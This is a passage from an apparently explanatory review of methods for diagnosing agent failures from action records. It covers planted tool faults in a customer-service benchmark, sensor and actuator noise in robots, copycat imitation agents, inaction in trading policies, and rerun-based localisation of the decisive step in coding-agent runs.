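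The proposed remedy is to separate the tokens that follow a tool call from the rest and track the 95th percentile of the size of their log-ratios. In Microsoft's experiments, this percentile grew steadily after tool calls but stayed level or fell in text-only contexts. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth, which supports the view that tool outputs caused it. However, the 95th percentile doesn't show how extreme the top 5% of tokens are, so it would miss the token in the example unless such tokens made up more than 5% of those after tool calls. Microsoft also plotted the whole distribution, which can show rarer extremes.

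*SimpleTIR* (2025) reports that tool feedback in early turns led to very low token probabilities in later turns, followed by exploding gradients. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) tracked the probability that a search agent assigned to correct responses. It declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply after step 120, when the gradients surged. In that run, the slow decline was the earlier sign, but detecting it required recording the probabilities of correct responses separately.

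Microsoft's evidence is weaker on how much warning its measure gives. Microsoft describes the experiments as small, short and designed for "diagnostic clarity rather than statistical power". Its account does not include how often growth in the extreme ratios led to a failed run, or how often it occurred in runs that finished normally. Engineers can use the measure to decide which contexts to inspect, but they have no tested threshold for stopping a run.

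## Experiments that plant a known fault

Khlifi and colleagues could only guess why MAPPO relied on one action. An experimenter can remove this uncertainty by creating the fault. They take a working agent, corrupt one thing, such as a sensor reading or the result of a tool call, and check whether the agent's actions reveal the fault.

An analyst *detects* a fault if the action record differs from that of a healthy run. To *identify* the fault, the analyst must also distinguish its record from those of other faults. If dust on the camera and a slipping wheel both make the warehouse robot wait more often, a rise in waiting is enough to detect a fault but not to tell which one it is. A test of identification therefore needs at least two kinds of fault. It also needs healthy runs, analyzed the same way, to expose any method that detects every fault only because it flags every run.

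### Three ways to corrupt a tool result

Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, planted faults in the retail part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model. At each decision it can call one of 16 tools, some of which read records and some of which change them, or reply to the customer, so it has 17 possible actions. Xu and colleagues altered the result of a single order lookup partway through each task, in one of three ways:

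- An error message replaces the whole order record, as if the call had failed.
- A false order status replaces the true one. The false value is one of the seven legal statuses, but it changes what the shop's rules allow the agent to do.
- A false payment identifier replaces the true one. It has the right format but doesn't belong to the customer.

The database itself stayed correct, so another lookup would have returned the truth.

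Xu and colleagues compute the action probabilities from the model's next-token distribution immediately after the tool result. This distribution gives the probability that the model starts a tool call, and they assign the rest to replying. They divide the tool-call probability among the 16 tools using the probabilities of the tokens in each tool's name. If the model starts a tool call with probability 0.9 and then names the order-lookup tool with probability 0.7, the lookup has a probability of 0.63 and the reply has 0.1.

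Xu and colleagues paired each corrupted case with a clean one that had the same task and the same conversation up to the altered result. To keep the conversations identical, they replayed the benchmark's reference actions instead of letting the agent choose its own. They then subtracted the clean value of each measure from the corrupted one.

This pairing matters because the tasks differ so much. In 35 of the 53 usable tasks, the agent's clean runs gave a combined probability above 0.99 to two tools that re-read current data. In another 14, that probability was below 0.01. If Xu and colleagues had compared two separate groups of 53 such tasks, the mix of tasks alone would have given the difference in averages a standard error of about 0.09. Comparing each task with itself removes that source of noise.

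### Where the probability went

The clean agent almost always gave one action nearly all the probability. Its median entropy was 0.005 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), and the maximum possible was ln 17 ≈ 2.83. A distribution that gives one action a probability of 0.9994 and another the rest has about the same entropy as this median. Entropy could hardly fall further in most tasks, so Xu and colleagues separately analyzed the tasks where the clean agent's entropy was above 0.01 nats.

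| | Failed call | False status | False payment identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with clean entropy above 0.01 nats | 22 | 20 | 16 |
| Entropy fell below 0.01 nats | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Most probable action changed | 15 | 6 | 0 |

A failed call usually made the agent more certain of its next action, so an alarm triggered by rising entropy would have missed most of these failures. The false status raised entropy sharply in a few tasks, once by 1.20 nats, but lowered it in others. At later decisions, the median change in entropy was within 0.0011 nats of zero for all three faults.

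The actions that gained probability were more informative. After a failed call, the probability of re-reading data rose in 34 of the 53 tasks and fell in 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about once in 50 million experiments. After a false status, that probability showed no clear direction, rising in 17 tasks and falling in 14.

Xu and colleagues also tracked the most probable action through the rest of each replay. The failed call changed it at 28 decisions, 16 of them to a tool that re-reads data, usually to repeat the failed lookup. The false status changed it at 15 decisions, 9 of them to a write action (8 to the same tool) and none to a tool that re-reads data. If all 43 changes were independent, there would be about a 1 in 9,000 chance that none of the 16 re-reads fell among the 15 false-status changes. But one task can contribute several changes,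 so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

Entropy cannot capture this difference, just as it could not distinguish policy A from policy C. Suppose that without a fault, the agent re-reads the order with probability 0.6 and cancels it with probability 0.4. One fault changes these probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02, and another changes them to 0.02 and 0.98. Both faults reduce entropy from 0.67 to 0.10 nats, but only the second makes the agent likely to cancel a customer's order.

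Even so, an analyst watching a live agent could not tell from a shift towards write actions that a status was false. As Xu and colleagues point out, the action distribution depends on what the tool result implies, not on whether it is true. An order that really had that status would push the agent towards the same action. The experimenters could recognise the shift as an error only because they had an uncorrupted version of the same case for comparison, which a live system lacks.

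The false payment identifier never changed the most probable action, but it could still have been harmful. The 17 categories cover the agent's choice of tool but not the details it passes to that tool, so an agent that called the right refund tool with the wrong account would look normal.

A second measure partly filled this gap. Xu and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to the returned text, first given only the tool's description and then given the whole conversation. Given only the description, the failed call's text was less probable than the clean result in all 53 tasks. The false identifier made the conversation less helpful for predicting the text in 30 of the 31 tasks where the true identifier had already appeared, and in none of the other six. The false status did not consistently change this measure, although it did affect the agent's actions.

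Xu and colleagues tested one model, one domain and one place in each conversation. They compared groups of tasks and did not test a rule for naming the fault in a single run. The replay is also artificial because, after a failed lookup, it continues with the action that would have followed a successful one, even if the agent would have tried again. Two calls later, the reference action was no longer the agent's most probable action in a third to a half of the tasks, even in clean runs. The results therefore show the agent's immediate reaction to a fault, but not whether it would have recovered or finished the task.

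### Noise in a robot's sensors and actuators

An engineer working on a robot would like to know whether a sensor or an actuator (a motor or other moving part) has failed. In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) trained a simulated arm to reach a target and measured how much knowing the arm's state reduced uncertainty about its action. To count how often each state and action occurred, they divided the arm's position relative to the target into 1,000 cells and its movements into 343 actions.

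Over 200,000 training steps, the mutual information between state and action rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits, while the average attempt shortened from about 450 steps to 4. Bias from short logs probably doesn't explain the rise, because Reid and colleagues added each new batch of data to all the earlier ones, so the bias shrank as training went on. The shorter attempts are the evidence that the arm had learned the task, since mutual information can also be high for a policy that always chooses wrongly.

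Reid and colleagues then froze the policy and added random noise to either the arm's observations or its movements. The table shows how several kinds of mutual information changed, in bits, at the lower of the two actuator noise levels they tried.

| Mutual information between | Sensor noise | Actuator noise |
|---|---|---|
| State and action | −0.058 | +0.003 |
| Action and next state | −0.668 | −0.177 |
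| State and action together, and next state | −0.589 | −0.119 |
| State and next state | −1.83 | −0.80 |

They conclude that the pattern identifies the source of the fault. They describe the drop in state-action coupling under sensor noise as pronounced, but it was only 0.058 bits, about 2% of the level reached in training, and smaller than the likely error in the estimate. Each estimate used 2,000 steps, and after the noise began the arm used about 61 different actions. It visited about 27 cells under actuator noise and up to 38 under sensor noise. The bias formula given earlier therefore yields about 0.6 bits for actuator noise and 0.8 for sensor noise. The formula is only approximate here, but a 0.2-bit difference in bias would be much larger than the measured drop.

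The other three rows separate the two faults more clearly, but they depend on what happened after each action as well as on the agent's choices. They also vary with both the type of fault and its severity. When Reid and colleagues increased the variance of the actuator noise tenfold, the mutual information between state and next state fell by 1.32 bits, much closer to the 1.83-bit drop for sensor noise. The researchers tested only one level of sensor noise, so a weaker sensor fault might look like a strong actuator fault. They repeated the training with four random seeds and found similar patterns, but report detailed results for only one.

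In a larger follow-up, *The Informational Cost of Agency*, the same group (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026) applied eight disturbances, including sensor noise, actuator noise and stronger gravity, to 21 trained agents that controlled a simulated running robot. They monitored four measures of how well observations, actions and outcomes predict one another, and counted a fault as detected if any measure ever moved more than three standard deviations from its normal value. This test detected 89.3% of the 168 planted faults, compared with 44.0% for the same test applied to reward.

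The 89.3% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Each trial had roughly 700 overlapping measurement windows after the fault began. If a measure followed a normal distribution with no fault present, 0.27% of its windows would cross the threshold, or about two per trial. Four measures also have more chances to cross than reward alone, so it is fairer to compare reward's 44.0% with the 73.2% caught by the best single measure. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for false alarms on separate healthy runs, and they leave automatically identifying the type of fault to future work.

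### Planting the previous action in the observation

A driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking a moment later, so an agent that learns to drive by imitation and can see its last action may learn to repeat it and ignore the road. To induce this fault, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trained agents on two control tasks and three Atari games with the expert's previous action added to the observation. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. For comparison, they trained identical agents on the same demonstrations without the previous action.

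Both kinds of agent predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on unseen demonstrations. In Pong, the agents with the clue had lower prediction error but scored worse when they played. Across the tasks, the agents with the clue needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never caught up. De Haan and colleagues also cite driving results from Dequan Wang and colleagues. A car that could see its own past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that could not, but it covered 145 units of distance instead of 269 and had about twice as many collisions.

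Comparing actions in the wrong states would therefore have favoured the faulty agent. Suppose an expert driver repeats the previous choice, to brake or not, in 98% of video frames. An agent that always copies the previous choice matches the expert in 98% of frames on the expert's recordings. On the road it never starts to brake, because it keeps copying its own earlier choice not to. The copying becomes visible only when the agent's observations include its own past actions.

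To find the misleading input, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act with different parts of its observation hidden. They then ran it with various parts hidden and looked for the combination that earned the most reward. On the two control tasks, this search identified the planted clue within tens of runs. They could confirm this because they had planted the clue themselves.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named this failure the copycat problem, and *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) still treats it as a significant challenge for driving systems. The copycat problem resembles the frequency bias of the smallest Gemma model, though that model repeated actions listed in its prompt.

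Later research suggests that some newer robot policies have the opposite problem. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured copying from action records alone. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it, and compared its error on the expert's runs with its error on the agent's:

Predictability ratio = error on expert's runs / error on agent's runs

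A ratio above 1 means the agent's actions follow from its previous actions more closely than the expert's do. Older policies, which predict a single best action, had ratios above 1 on three simulated tasks. *Diffusion policies*, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, had ratios far below 1. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of the past. Random variation in the generated actions would also lower the ratio, so a low ratio alone does not establish that the policy underuses the past.

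When Torne and colleagues trained diffusion policies to predict their past actions as well as future ones, the ratio moved close to the expert's and success rates rose. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* and found that part of the benefit came from freezing the component that processes images, another feature of the training. They also found that long histories did much less harm with a suitable network design and enough data. They say nobody has yet rigorously tested how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

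### When a second agent looks for the faults

An experimenter can also train a second agent to choose which disturbance to apply. *RoboFail* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2024) used PPO to train an agent that changed the scene around a simulated robot arm, for example by making the table red. This agent earned 1,000 points when the arm failed and lost a small amount when it succeeded. After training, *RoboFail* treated the agent's probability of choosing each change as the likelihood that the arm would fail under that change.

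The searcher's probabilities differ from failure rates because they have to add up to 1 across all the changes. Suppose there are ten possible changes, and under every one of them, one arm fails 90% of the time and another fails 5% of the time. A searcher has no reason to prefer any change for either arm, so it could give each change a probability of 0.1 for both. And if an arm fails in 60% of runs with a red table and 55% with a green one, a searcher that maximises its reward should always choose red, which would make the green table look safe.

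Sagar and Senanayake warn that a low value for one condition does not necessarily mean a low chance of failure, but they also write that the value can be interpreted as the probability of failure in that environment. They treat high entropy in the searcher's choices as a sign of broad vulnerability, although a uniformly reliable arm could produce the same entropy. A searcher can help find conditions worth testing, but the experimenter has to run the arm repeatedly in each condition and count the failures to get a failure rate.

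### When inaction is a mistake

An agent that keeps choosing to do nothing may have a fault, or doing nothing may be the best choice. In trading, for example, each trade costs money, so when the evidence of a price change is weak, the best policy is to keep the current position. Neither the number of trades nor the total return shows whether a trader was right to wait or missed opportunities.

*When Is Inaction a Mistake?* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a simulated market where a nearly optimal reference policy could be calculated. A hidden signal partly predicted the next return. At each step, a policy could bet on a rise, bet on a fall or hold no position, and it paid a fee whenever it changed position. Zeng and colleagues trained 50 policies with PPO. Each policy received only a noisy reading of the current signal, while the reference also used earlier readings. They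 then checked the policies' inaction in four stages.

1. They look for states where the reference would gain by trading but the policy keeps its position with a probability above 0.9. They call the gain it passes up the *missed advantage*, and flag a policy that misses more than 10% of the total available.
2. They average the reference's action values over all the situations that the policy cannot tell apart. A high reading after several other high readings is probably real, while one after several low readings may be noise, but a policy that receives only the current reading has to treat them alike.
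3. They calculate whether a single trade would help if the original policy then took over again.
4. They replace the policy with a new rule that uses the same information, and let this rule make every decision.

The table gives the results when the noise was as large as the variation in the signal.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare with the full reference | 49 of 50 policies flagged |
| 2. Allow for the policy's limited information | 38 of 50 policies flagged |
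| 3. Change one action, then return to the policy | The trade no longer helps for 99.3% of the missed advantage |
| 4. Use the new rule at every step | All 50 policies improve, by an average reward of 0.245 per step |

The last two results are compatible because a trade often pays off only if the right decisions follow it. Suppose opening and closing a position each cost 1, and the position will earn 1, 0.9 and 0.8 over the next three steps. Opening it, holding it for three steps and then closing it earns 2.7 − 2 = 0.7. If the original policy takes over after one step and closes the position, the same opening trade earns 1 − 2 = −1. The warehouse robot that neither approached the ordered shelf nor lifted it had the same problem.

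Inaction can therefore be the right choice for the current policy and still be part of a bad policy. An engineer needs the answer from stage 3 to override single decisions and the answer from stage 4 to retrain or replace the policy.

Zeng and colleagues planted three faults to check the method. They used two gaps to tell the first two faults apart. The *information gap* is the value lost because the policy lacks information that the reference has. The *action gap* is the further value lost because the policy doesn't choose the best action given the information it has.

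| Planted fault | How they created it | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Hide what earlier readings imply, then choose the best action on what remains | Information gap of 0.180, action gap of 0 |
| Action | Keep the current position wherever the reference would trade | Information gap of 0, action gap of 0.492 |
| Continuation | Take the reference's action now, then follow the worst available rule | The current action is correct, but 97.8% of the advantage reverses |

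All three signatures appeared as Zeng and colleagues had predicted. This is a useful check on the calculations but weak evidence that the method would identify faults in practice, because the signatures follow closely from the definitions. For example, an agent that chooses the best action given its available information must have an action gap of zero. Trained policies can also have several faults at once. In the noisy market, the 50 policies averaged an information gap of 0.099 and an action gap of 0.193. Zeng and colleagues state that the signatures do not show what in the training caused a fault.

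Changing the information the policies received gave a more independent test. When policies received the last eight readings instead of one, the number flagged at stage 1 fell from 49 to 38, but the average missed advantage stayed about the same (0.243 and 0.252). When they received an estimate that optimally combined all past readings, the number flagged fell to 23 and the average missed advantage fell to 0.127. An analyst who counted only flagged policies would have wrongly concluded that the eight readings reduced the loss.

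The full method requires a market model and a reference policy as well as an action record, so Zeng and colleagues could not apply all of it to real prices. They tested only a replacement rule, using historical Bitcoin data and 50 newly trained policies. When a policy was very likely to keep its position despite strong buying or selling pressure, the rule took a position in the direction of that pressure and held it for an hour. They chose the rule's settings on 2024 data and tested it on 2025 data, where it improved 46 of the 50 policies, with an overall average gain of 1.35 percentage points a day.

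The rule was designed to correct inaction, but the whole gain came from lower trading costs. Before costs, the policies did slightly worse with the rule than without it. Forcing the policies to hold for an hour may have helped by preventing other trades, and the test does not separate this from the benefit of acting on the market signal. Zeng and colleagues also caution that the changed policies improved on the originals but did not necessarily make money.

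## Experiments that change or resample actions to find the failing step

When a fault wasn't planted by an experimenter, the analyst has to find it, and might start with the least certain or most unusual action in the log. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, provide a test of how well this works. They took 247 crashes by a simulated car on a highway and 62 plant deaths on a simulated tomato farm. In each case they picked one step shortly before the failure and tried other actions there, keeping the traffic or weather unchanged.

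Changing the step where the agent was least certain prevented 53% of the crashes and none of the plant deaths. Changing the step where it was most certain prevented 15% of the crashes and 90% of the plant deaths. The plants often died because the agent did not harvest them in time, and it was apparently confident when it made that mistake.

### Two ways to test a step

An odd action may also come after the run can no longer succeed, as when the warehouse robot waits in the west aisle after taking the wrong turn at the junction. Suppose an analyst reloads the simulator at each point of one such run and lets the robot continue many times from there. The robot delivers the shelf in 72% of reruns from the start, but in none from after the turn west. The turn therefore eliminated the robot's chance of success, so the later waiting could not have reduced it further.

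In another failed run, the robot turns east and then waits beneath the ordered shelf. Its chance of delivery rises from 0.72 to 0.90 after the turn and falls to 0 after the wait. The gain of 0.18 and the loss of 0.90 add up to the same net loss of 0.72.

The analyst could also replace an action, for instance by forcing the robot east at the junction and then letting it continue. The robot would deliver in 90% of these runs. The analyst needs to compare this rate with the 72% the robot achieves without intervention, because an agent that acts partly at random can succeed on a second attempt by luck. A single successful run after a change is therefore weak evidence that the change helped.

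### Replacing decisions with a default action

In 2021, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, adapted a method that programmers use to find bugs. Statistical fault localisation runs a program on many tests and ranks its lines by how closely their execution goes together with failure. Pouget and colleagues ranked the states of a trained agent instead:

1. Choose a default action, such as repeating the previous action.
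2. Run the policy many times. In each run, use the default in a random selection of states and the policy's own action in the rest.
3. Label each run as passed or failed, for example by whether its reward exceeded a threshold.
4. For each state, count the passed and failed runs with and without the default, and convert the counts into a score.
5. Rank the states by score.

They used four scoring formulas. One of them, the Ochiai score, is

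score = F_d / √[(F_d + F_o)(F_d + P_d)]

where F_d is the number of failed runs that took the default action in the state, F_o is the number of failed runs that kept the policy's own action there, and P_d is the number of passed runs that took the default. The paper describes the counts the other way round, with runs that kept the policy's own action in the place of F_d and vice versa. That reading would give the lowest scores to the states that matter most, so the example here counts runs that took the default.

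Suppose the warehouse robot drives down an aisle, turns at a junction and lifts a shelf, and the default is to repeat the previous action.

| Run | Aisle | Junction | Shelf | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Default | Own | Own | Passed |
| 2 | Own | Default | Not reached | Failed |
| 3 | Default | Own | Default | Failed |
| 4 | Own | Own | Own | Passed |
| **Score** | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 | |

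For the junction, F_d is 1 (run 2), F_o is 1 (run 3) and P_d is 0, which gives 1/√(2 × 1) ≈ 0.71. The shelf scores higher because only runs that reach a state count towards its score, and run 2 never reached the shelf. The aisle gets 0.50, although driving on is harmless there, because run 3 happened to use the default both in the aisle and at the shelf. More runs would separate such coincidences from real causes.

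To test the rankings, Pouget and colleagues kept the policy's own actions in the top-ranked states and used the default everywhere else. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the policy regained 90% of its original reward by using its own actions in 31% of the states, which accounted for 22% of its steps. With a random ranking, it needed 65% of the states. In Space Invaders, 30% of the states were enough, but they accounted for 93% of the steps, so the policy was hardly any simpler in practice. In 6 of the 23 Atari games, the policy never regained 90%, because the test runs had covered too few of the states that came up later. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, since Pouget and colleagues took the best of the four formulas at each point.

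With a random action as the default, the results were similar or slightly worse, and in most games the difference was at most 10%. Pouget and colleagues conclude that the choice of default does not affect their overall findings, though it can change the score of an individual state. If the robot has to drive straight across a junction, the junction scores low when the default is to repeat the previous action, because that does no harm, but it would score high with a random default, which would often send the robot the wrong way. A score therefore measures how much worse the default is than the policy's action, which is not quite the same as how much the decision matters.

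The ranking is also of limited use for diagnosing a weak policy. In CartPole, a good and a bad policy chose the same action in 80% of the top-ranked tenth of states, and most of their differences were in lower-ranked states.

### The chance of success from each step

This kind of score requires many runs that pass through the same states. A coding agent's history of commands and outputs rarely repeats, so explaining one failed run requires returning to points within it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* for a language-model agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that checks fixes with tests. The agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, and had at most 100 steps per task.

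Their central measure is the *prefix value*, the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from its history h after t steps with the steps it has left:

V(hₜ) = P(success | hₜ, 100 − t steps left)

At the start of a run, V is the agent's pass rate on the task, and at the end of a failed run it is zero. The loss at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ). The losses over a failed run therefore add up to the pass rate, just as the losses divided among states earlier add up to the total loss. The measure uses the agent's own average behaviour as its reference, so it locates where this agent lost the task, even if a more capable agent could have recovered.

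Shen and colleagues first ran the agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. It solved 77 tasks every time and 28 never, and only 21 tasks had between two and six successes. They took failed runs from those 21, because a task the agent never solves leaves it nothing to lose. For each run they then followed a fixed schedule:

1. Re-execute the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment, and check after every step that the output and the files match the record. About a quarter of the runs did not match, mostly because a command printed random values, and the researchers dropped them.
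2. Let the agent continue eight times from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth after that.
3. Where success falls by 0.25 or more between two of these points, test steps in between until the fall lies between neighbouring steps.
4. Raise the number of reruns on both sides of the largest such fall to 32.
5. Find the *point of no return*, the earliest step after which the chance of success stays below 0.15 with 95% confidence. No successes in 24 reruns meets this criterion, with an upper bound of 0.10, and one success does not, with a bound of 0.19.

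### A harmless-looking search

One failed run involved a spacing bug in the plotting library matplotlib. At step 5 the agent read the code of the class SubFigure, and 9 of 32 reruns from there succeeded. At step 6 it searched for files related to another class, GridSpec, because it thought the spacing must be handled there, and none of the 32 reruns from that point succeeded. If the chance of success were the same at both steps, all nine successes would come from the step 5 reruns in only about 1 in 1,000 experiments. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers picked this step for its large drop in success rate.

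The search changed no files and looked like ordinary investigation. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent committing to a wrong explanation of the bug. Their experiment measured the combined effect of the step's written thought, command and output. Rerunning the agent with the search result in its history but without the thought would test their claim more directly.

Four language models also judged the transcript, each marking the first mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 chose step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full. OpenAI's o3 chose step 49, a test run that passed. The researchers' criterion placed the point of no return earlier, at step 6.

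One of 16 reruns from step 17 succeeded, so the chance of success after the "point of no return" is low but not zero. That result alone has an upper bound of about 0.24, which would not have met the criterion. In 4 of the 47 runs, the largest estimated drop comes after the point of no return. In two of these, the point of no return is step 0, before the agent had done anything, even though the agent had solved the same tasks in at least two of its eight original attempts.

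### Where the judges pointed

Across the 47 runs, the four judges marked 162 steps and answered "no mistake" 26 times. Shen and colleagues compared each marked step with the step that had the largest drop, which they call the decisive step.

| Position of the judge's mark | Marks |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 |
| At the largest drop | 7 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 |
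| After the point of no return | 43 |

A typical error by the judges is to mark a *symptom*, the step where a wrong idea becomes visible, instead of the step where the agent adopted it. In a failed run on the requests library, the agent decided at step 24 that a Python security fix explained the bug, and at step 25 it wrote a script to test the idea. At step 25, successful reruns fell from 6 of 16 to 2 of 24. GPT-5.5 and o3 marked step 35, where the agent applied its mistaken fix. Overall, 31% of the steps the judges marked were code edits, compared with 6% of the decisive steps.

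Marking the symptom does not explain all the errors. Many marks came too early, on a step that looked wrong but did not lower the chance of success, and only 3 of 138 were within one step of the first error message or failed test after an edit. The researchers measured the success rate before and after 95 marked steps and found no drop at 64 of them and a drop of at least 0.2 at only 4. This test is imprecise because, with 16 reruns on each side of a step, a true fall from 0.4 to 0.3 would show up as no drop about a third of the time.

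The judges' instructions explain part of the mismatch. The prompt defined an error as a "state-changing" thought or action that was wrong given the evidence at the time. By that definition, a file search isn't an error because it changes nothing in the repository, and a reasonable guess isn't one even if it leads the agent astray. A judge could therefore follow the definition and still miss the largest drop. But the definition also required the error to contribute to a wrong outcome, and both GPT-6 judges reported an error in 8 of 10 successful runs.

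A human annotator with a background in software engineering was not much better at finding the largest drop. Of the annotator's 23 marks on 30 failed runs, 2 coincided with it and 18 came after it. The annotator marked only 1 of the 10 successful runs, so avoiding false alarms appears to be a different skill from finding that drop.

Counting action types would not have found these steps either, because file reads and searches made up 81% of the decisive steps and 75% of all steps. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit.

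### The precision and cost of reruns

When the true chance of success is 0.3, an estimate from 32 reruns has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 32) ≈ 0.08. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.11, so a measured drop of 0.3 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. Many drops were smaller than 0.3. Only 17 of the 47 failures were what Shen and colleagues call *cliffs*, in which a single drop makes up at least half of the loss. The other 30 were *erosions*, in which the chance of success declined over several steps.

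To see how reliably the schedule finds the decisive step, they simulated it repeatedly on their own fitted curves. It found the exact step in 28% of the simulations and came within three steps in 47%. The judges matched the schedule's step exactly in 7 of 188 answers, partly because that step is itself uncertain, and even a perfect judge would often have been counted as wrong. A fairer measure is the share of a run's total loss that lies within one step of the chosen step. This share was 16% for the GPT-6 judges, compared with 4% for a randomly chosen step.

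Each run needed 331 reruns on average, for a total of 15,576. About 55 of the 331 only checked the judges' marks. Skipping the confirmation stage would reduce the remaining 276 to 147, but the schedule would then find the exact step in only 16% of simulations.

The shrinking step limit also makes the results harder to interpret. Running out of steps caused 31% of all reruns to fail, so some of the measured loss comes from having fewer steps left rather than from a bad decision. In ten of the runs, the researchers gave the agent a fresh 100 steps at each point. The decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six of them, and where it moved further, it moved later. A second agent, based on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, hit the limit more often, in 58% of reruns. The judges still performed similarly, picking the decisive step in 14 of 240 answers.

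### What restarting gains

If a run has gone wrong, starting again may be better than continuing. Shen and colleagues calculated the expected success rate on the affected tasks if the agent abandoned a run at various points and used its remaining steps for a fresh attempt.

| When the agent restarts | Expected success |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.44 |
| When a fresh attempt is better by at least 0.10 | 0.57 |
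| At the largest drop | 0.56 |
| At the point of no return | 0.53 |
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 |
| At a judge's mark | 0.36 to 0.41 |

The comparison puts the judges at a disadvantage because it assumes that a rule based on the measured values never interrupts a run that would have succeeded, while the judges' rule interrupts successful runs as often as the judges found mistakes in them. A direct test avoided part of this problem. For the 30 failed runs with a suitable restart point, the researchers started 240 fresh attempts, each limited to the number of steps the original run had left. Of these, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

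These gains show how much a good estimate of the prefix value would help, but using hundreds of reruns to get one is impractical in normal use. An engineer who had run them would usually have found a working fix among them already.

### Counterfactual actions and states

Rerunning shows where the chance of success fell, but not what the agent should have done instead. ACTER searches for alternatives to the last 5 actions before a highway crash or the last 10 before a plant died. It starts from slightly altered copies of the recorded actions, combines and mutates the better ones, and keeps only sequences that avert the failure under the original traffic or weather. Among these, it looks for sequences whose changes are few, small and recent, and that still work when conditions vary.

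The search found a remedy for 89% of the crashes and all the plant deaths, with an average of 2.36 different sequences per crash. Gajcin and Dusparic compared it with methods that could change only one action, which accounts for some of its advantage. In simulations with different traffic, the highway remedies averted the crash 85% of the time. On the farm, the success rate was zero for every method that found any remedy, including ACTER, which would mean that no remedy worked in different weather.

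Changing an action can prevent a failure that the action didn't cause. For example, braking earlier might prevent a crash that another driver caused. ACTER also replays a fixed list of actions, so its results show what those actions would have achieved, not how the agent would have reacted after the first change.

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) changes the state instead of the action. An engineer describes each state by a few factors, such as the position of a taxi, the location of its passenger and the destination. Starting from the state in question, the program changes one factor by one unit at a time and checks the policy's action after each change. The *robustness region* is the set of states it can reach without the action changing. The *minimal counterfactual* is the smallest change to the original state that produces a different action.

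For a trained taxi agent that had just reached its passenger, the action "pick up" had a region of three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger made the agent drive instead, as it should. In another state, where the agent had to drive south towards the passenger, the region contained 125 states. Halfway through training, the agent had wrongly chosen north in that state, and the region for that choice contained one state.

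The right region size therefore depends on the action, and an engineer has to judge whether the factors that change the action ought to matter. In a grid-navigation task, Elashkin and Grumberg found a region of two states around the action "move forward" and concluded that the agent lacked confidence there. A region can also be small where two actions are equally good and switching between them does no harm. The method requires a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and its regions can include states that never arise in practice. Because it queries the policy without running the task, it can show what an action depends on but not whether the action led to a failure.

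### When the bad action starts elsewhere

Even after an intervention has located the harmful action, the policy may not be at fault. *Where It Breaks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a Pac-Man agent based on Qwen3.5-9B. The agent reads a screenshot, updates a stored map and chooses a route. Other software then checks the route for danger and carries it out. To find which part has failed, Wang and colleagues propose returning to the same game state and changing the perception, the memory and the action one at a time.

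In one case, the agent misread Pac-Man's position by one cell and placed him inside a wall. The memory software assumed that any cell he occupied was open, so it replaced the wall with floor. The next reading of his position was correct, but the wall stayed missing from the map. A later route through that wall would look like a bad decision, and correcting the current screenshot reading would not prevent that route. Wang and colleagues caution that this is a single case, in a scene where the game itself showed a ghost overlapping a wall.

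The researchers tested another missing input on 431 states from four games. In every state, the agent had the correct position for Pac-Man and the correct set of pellets, but in 292 of them the safety check rejected every move it tested. Supplying the ghosts' true directions of movement reduced that number to 92, while supplying their exact pixel positions instead left it at 292. The check had therefore lacked information about motion, which a different choice of route would not have provided. Because these tests used isolated states, they do not show how many more games the agent would win.

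Wang and colleagues also changed the surrounding software without changing the model's weights. They added stricter safety checks and a rule that the agent must follow a chosen route unless it becomes unsafe. With three extra lives, the agent then cleared one fixed map in 62 of 64 games instead of 40. The benefit of the software depended on the policy that used it. A version of the model that was not trained on the game's images cleared 37 of 64 games with the stricter checks, whether or not it also had the route rule.

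A logged action may not be one the model chose. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a Connect Four agent built on a small Qwen model. One learned from game results, and the other also received rewards for individual moves. The version with move rewards won 65 of 180 games and the other won 75, which might suggest that those rewards had taught it to play worse.

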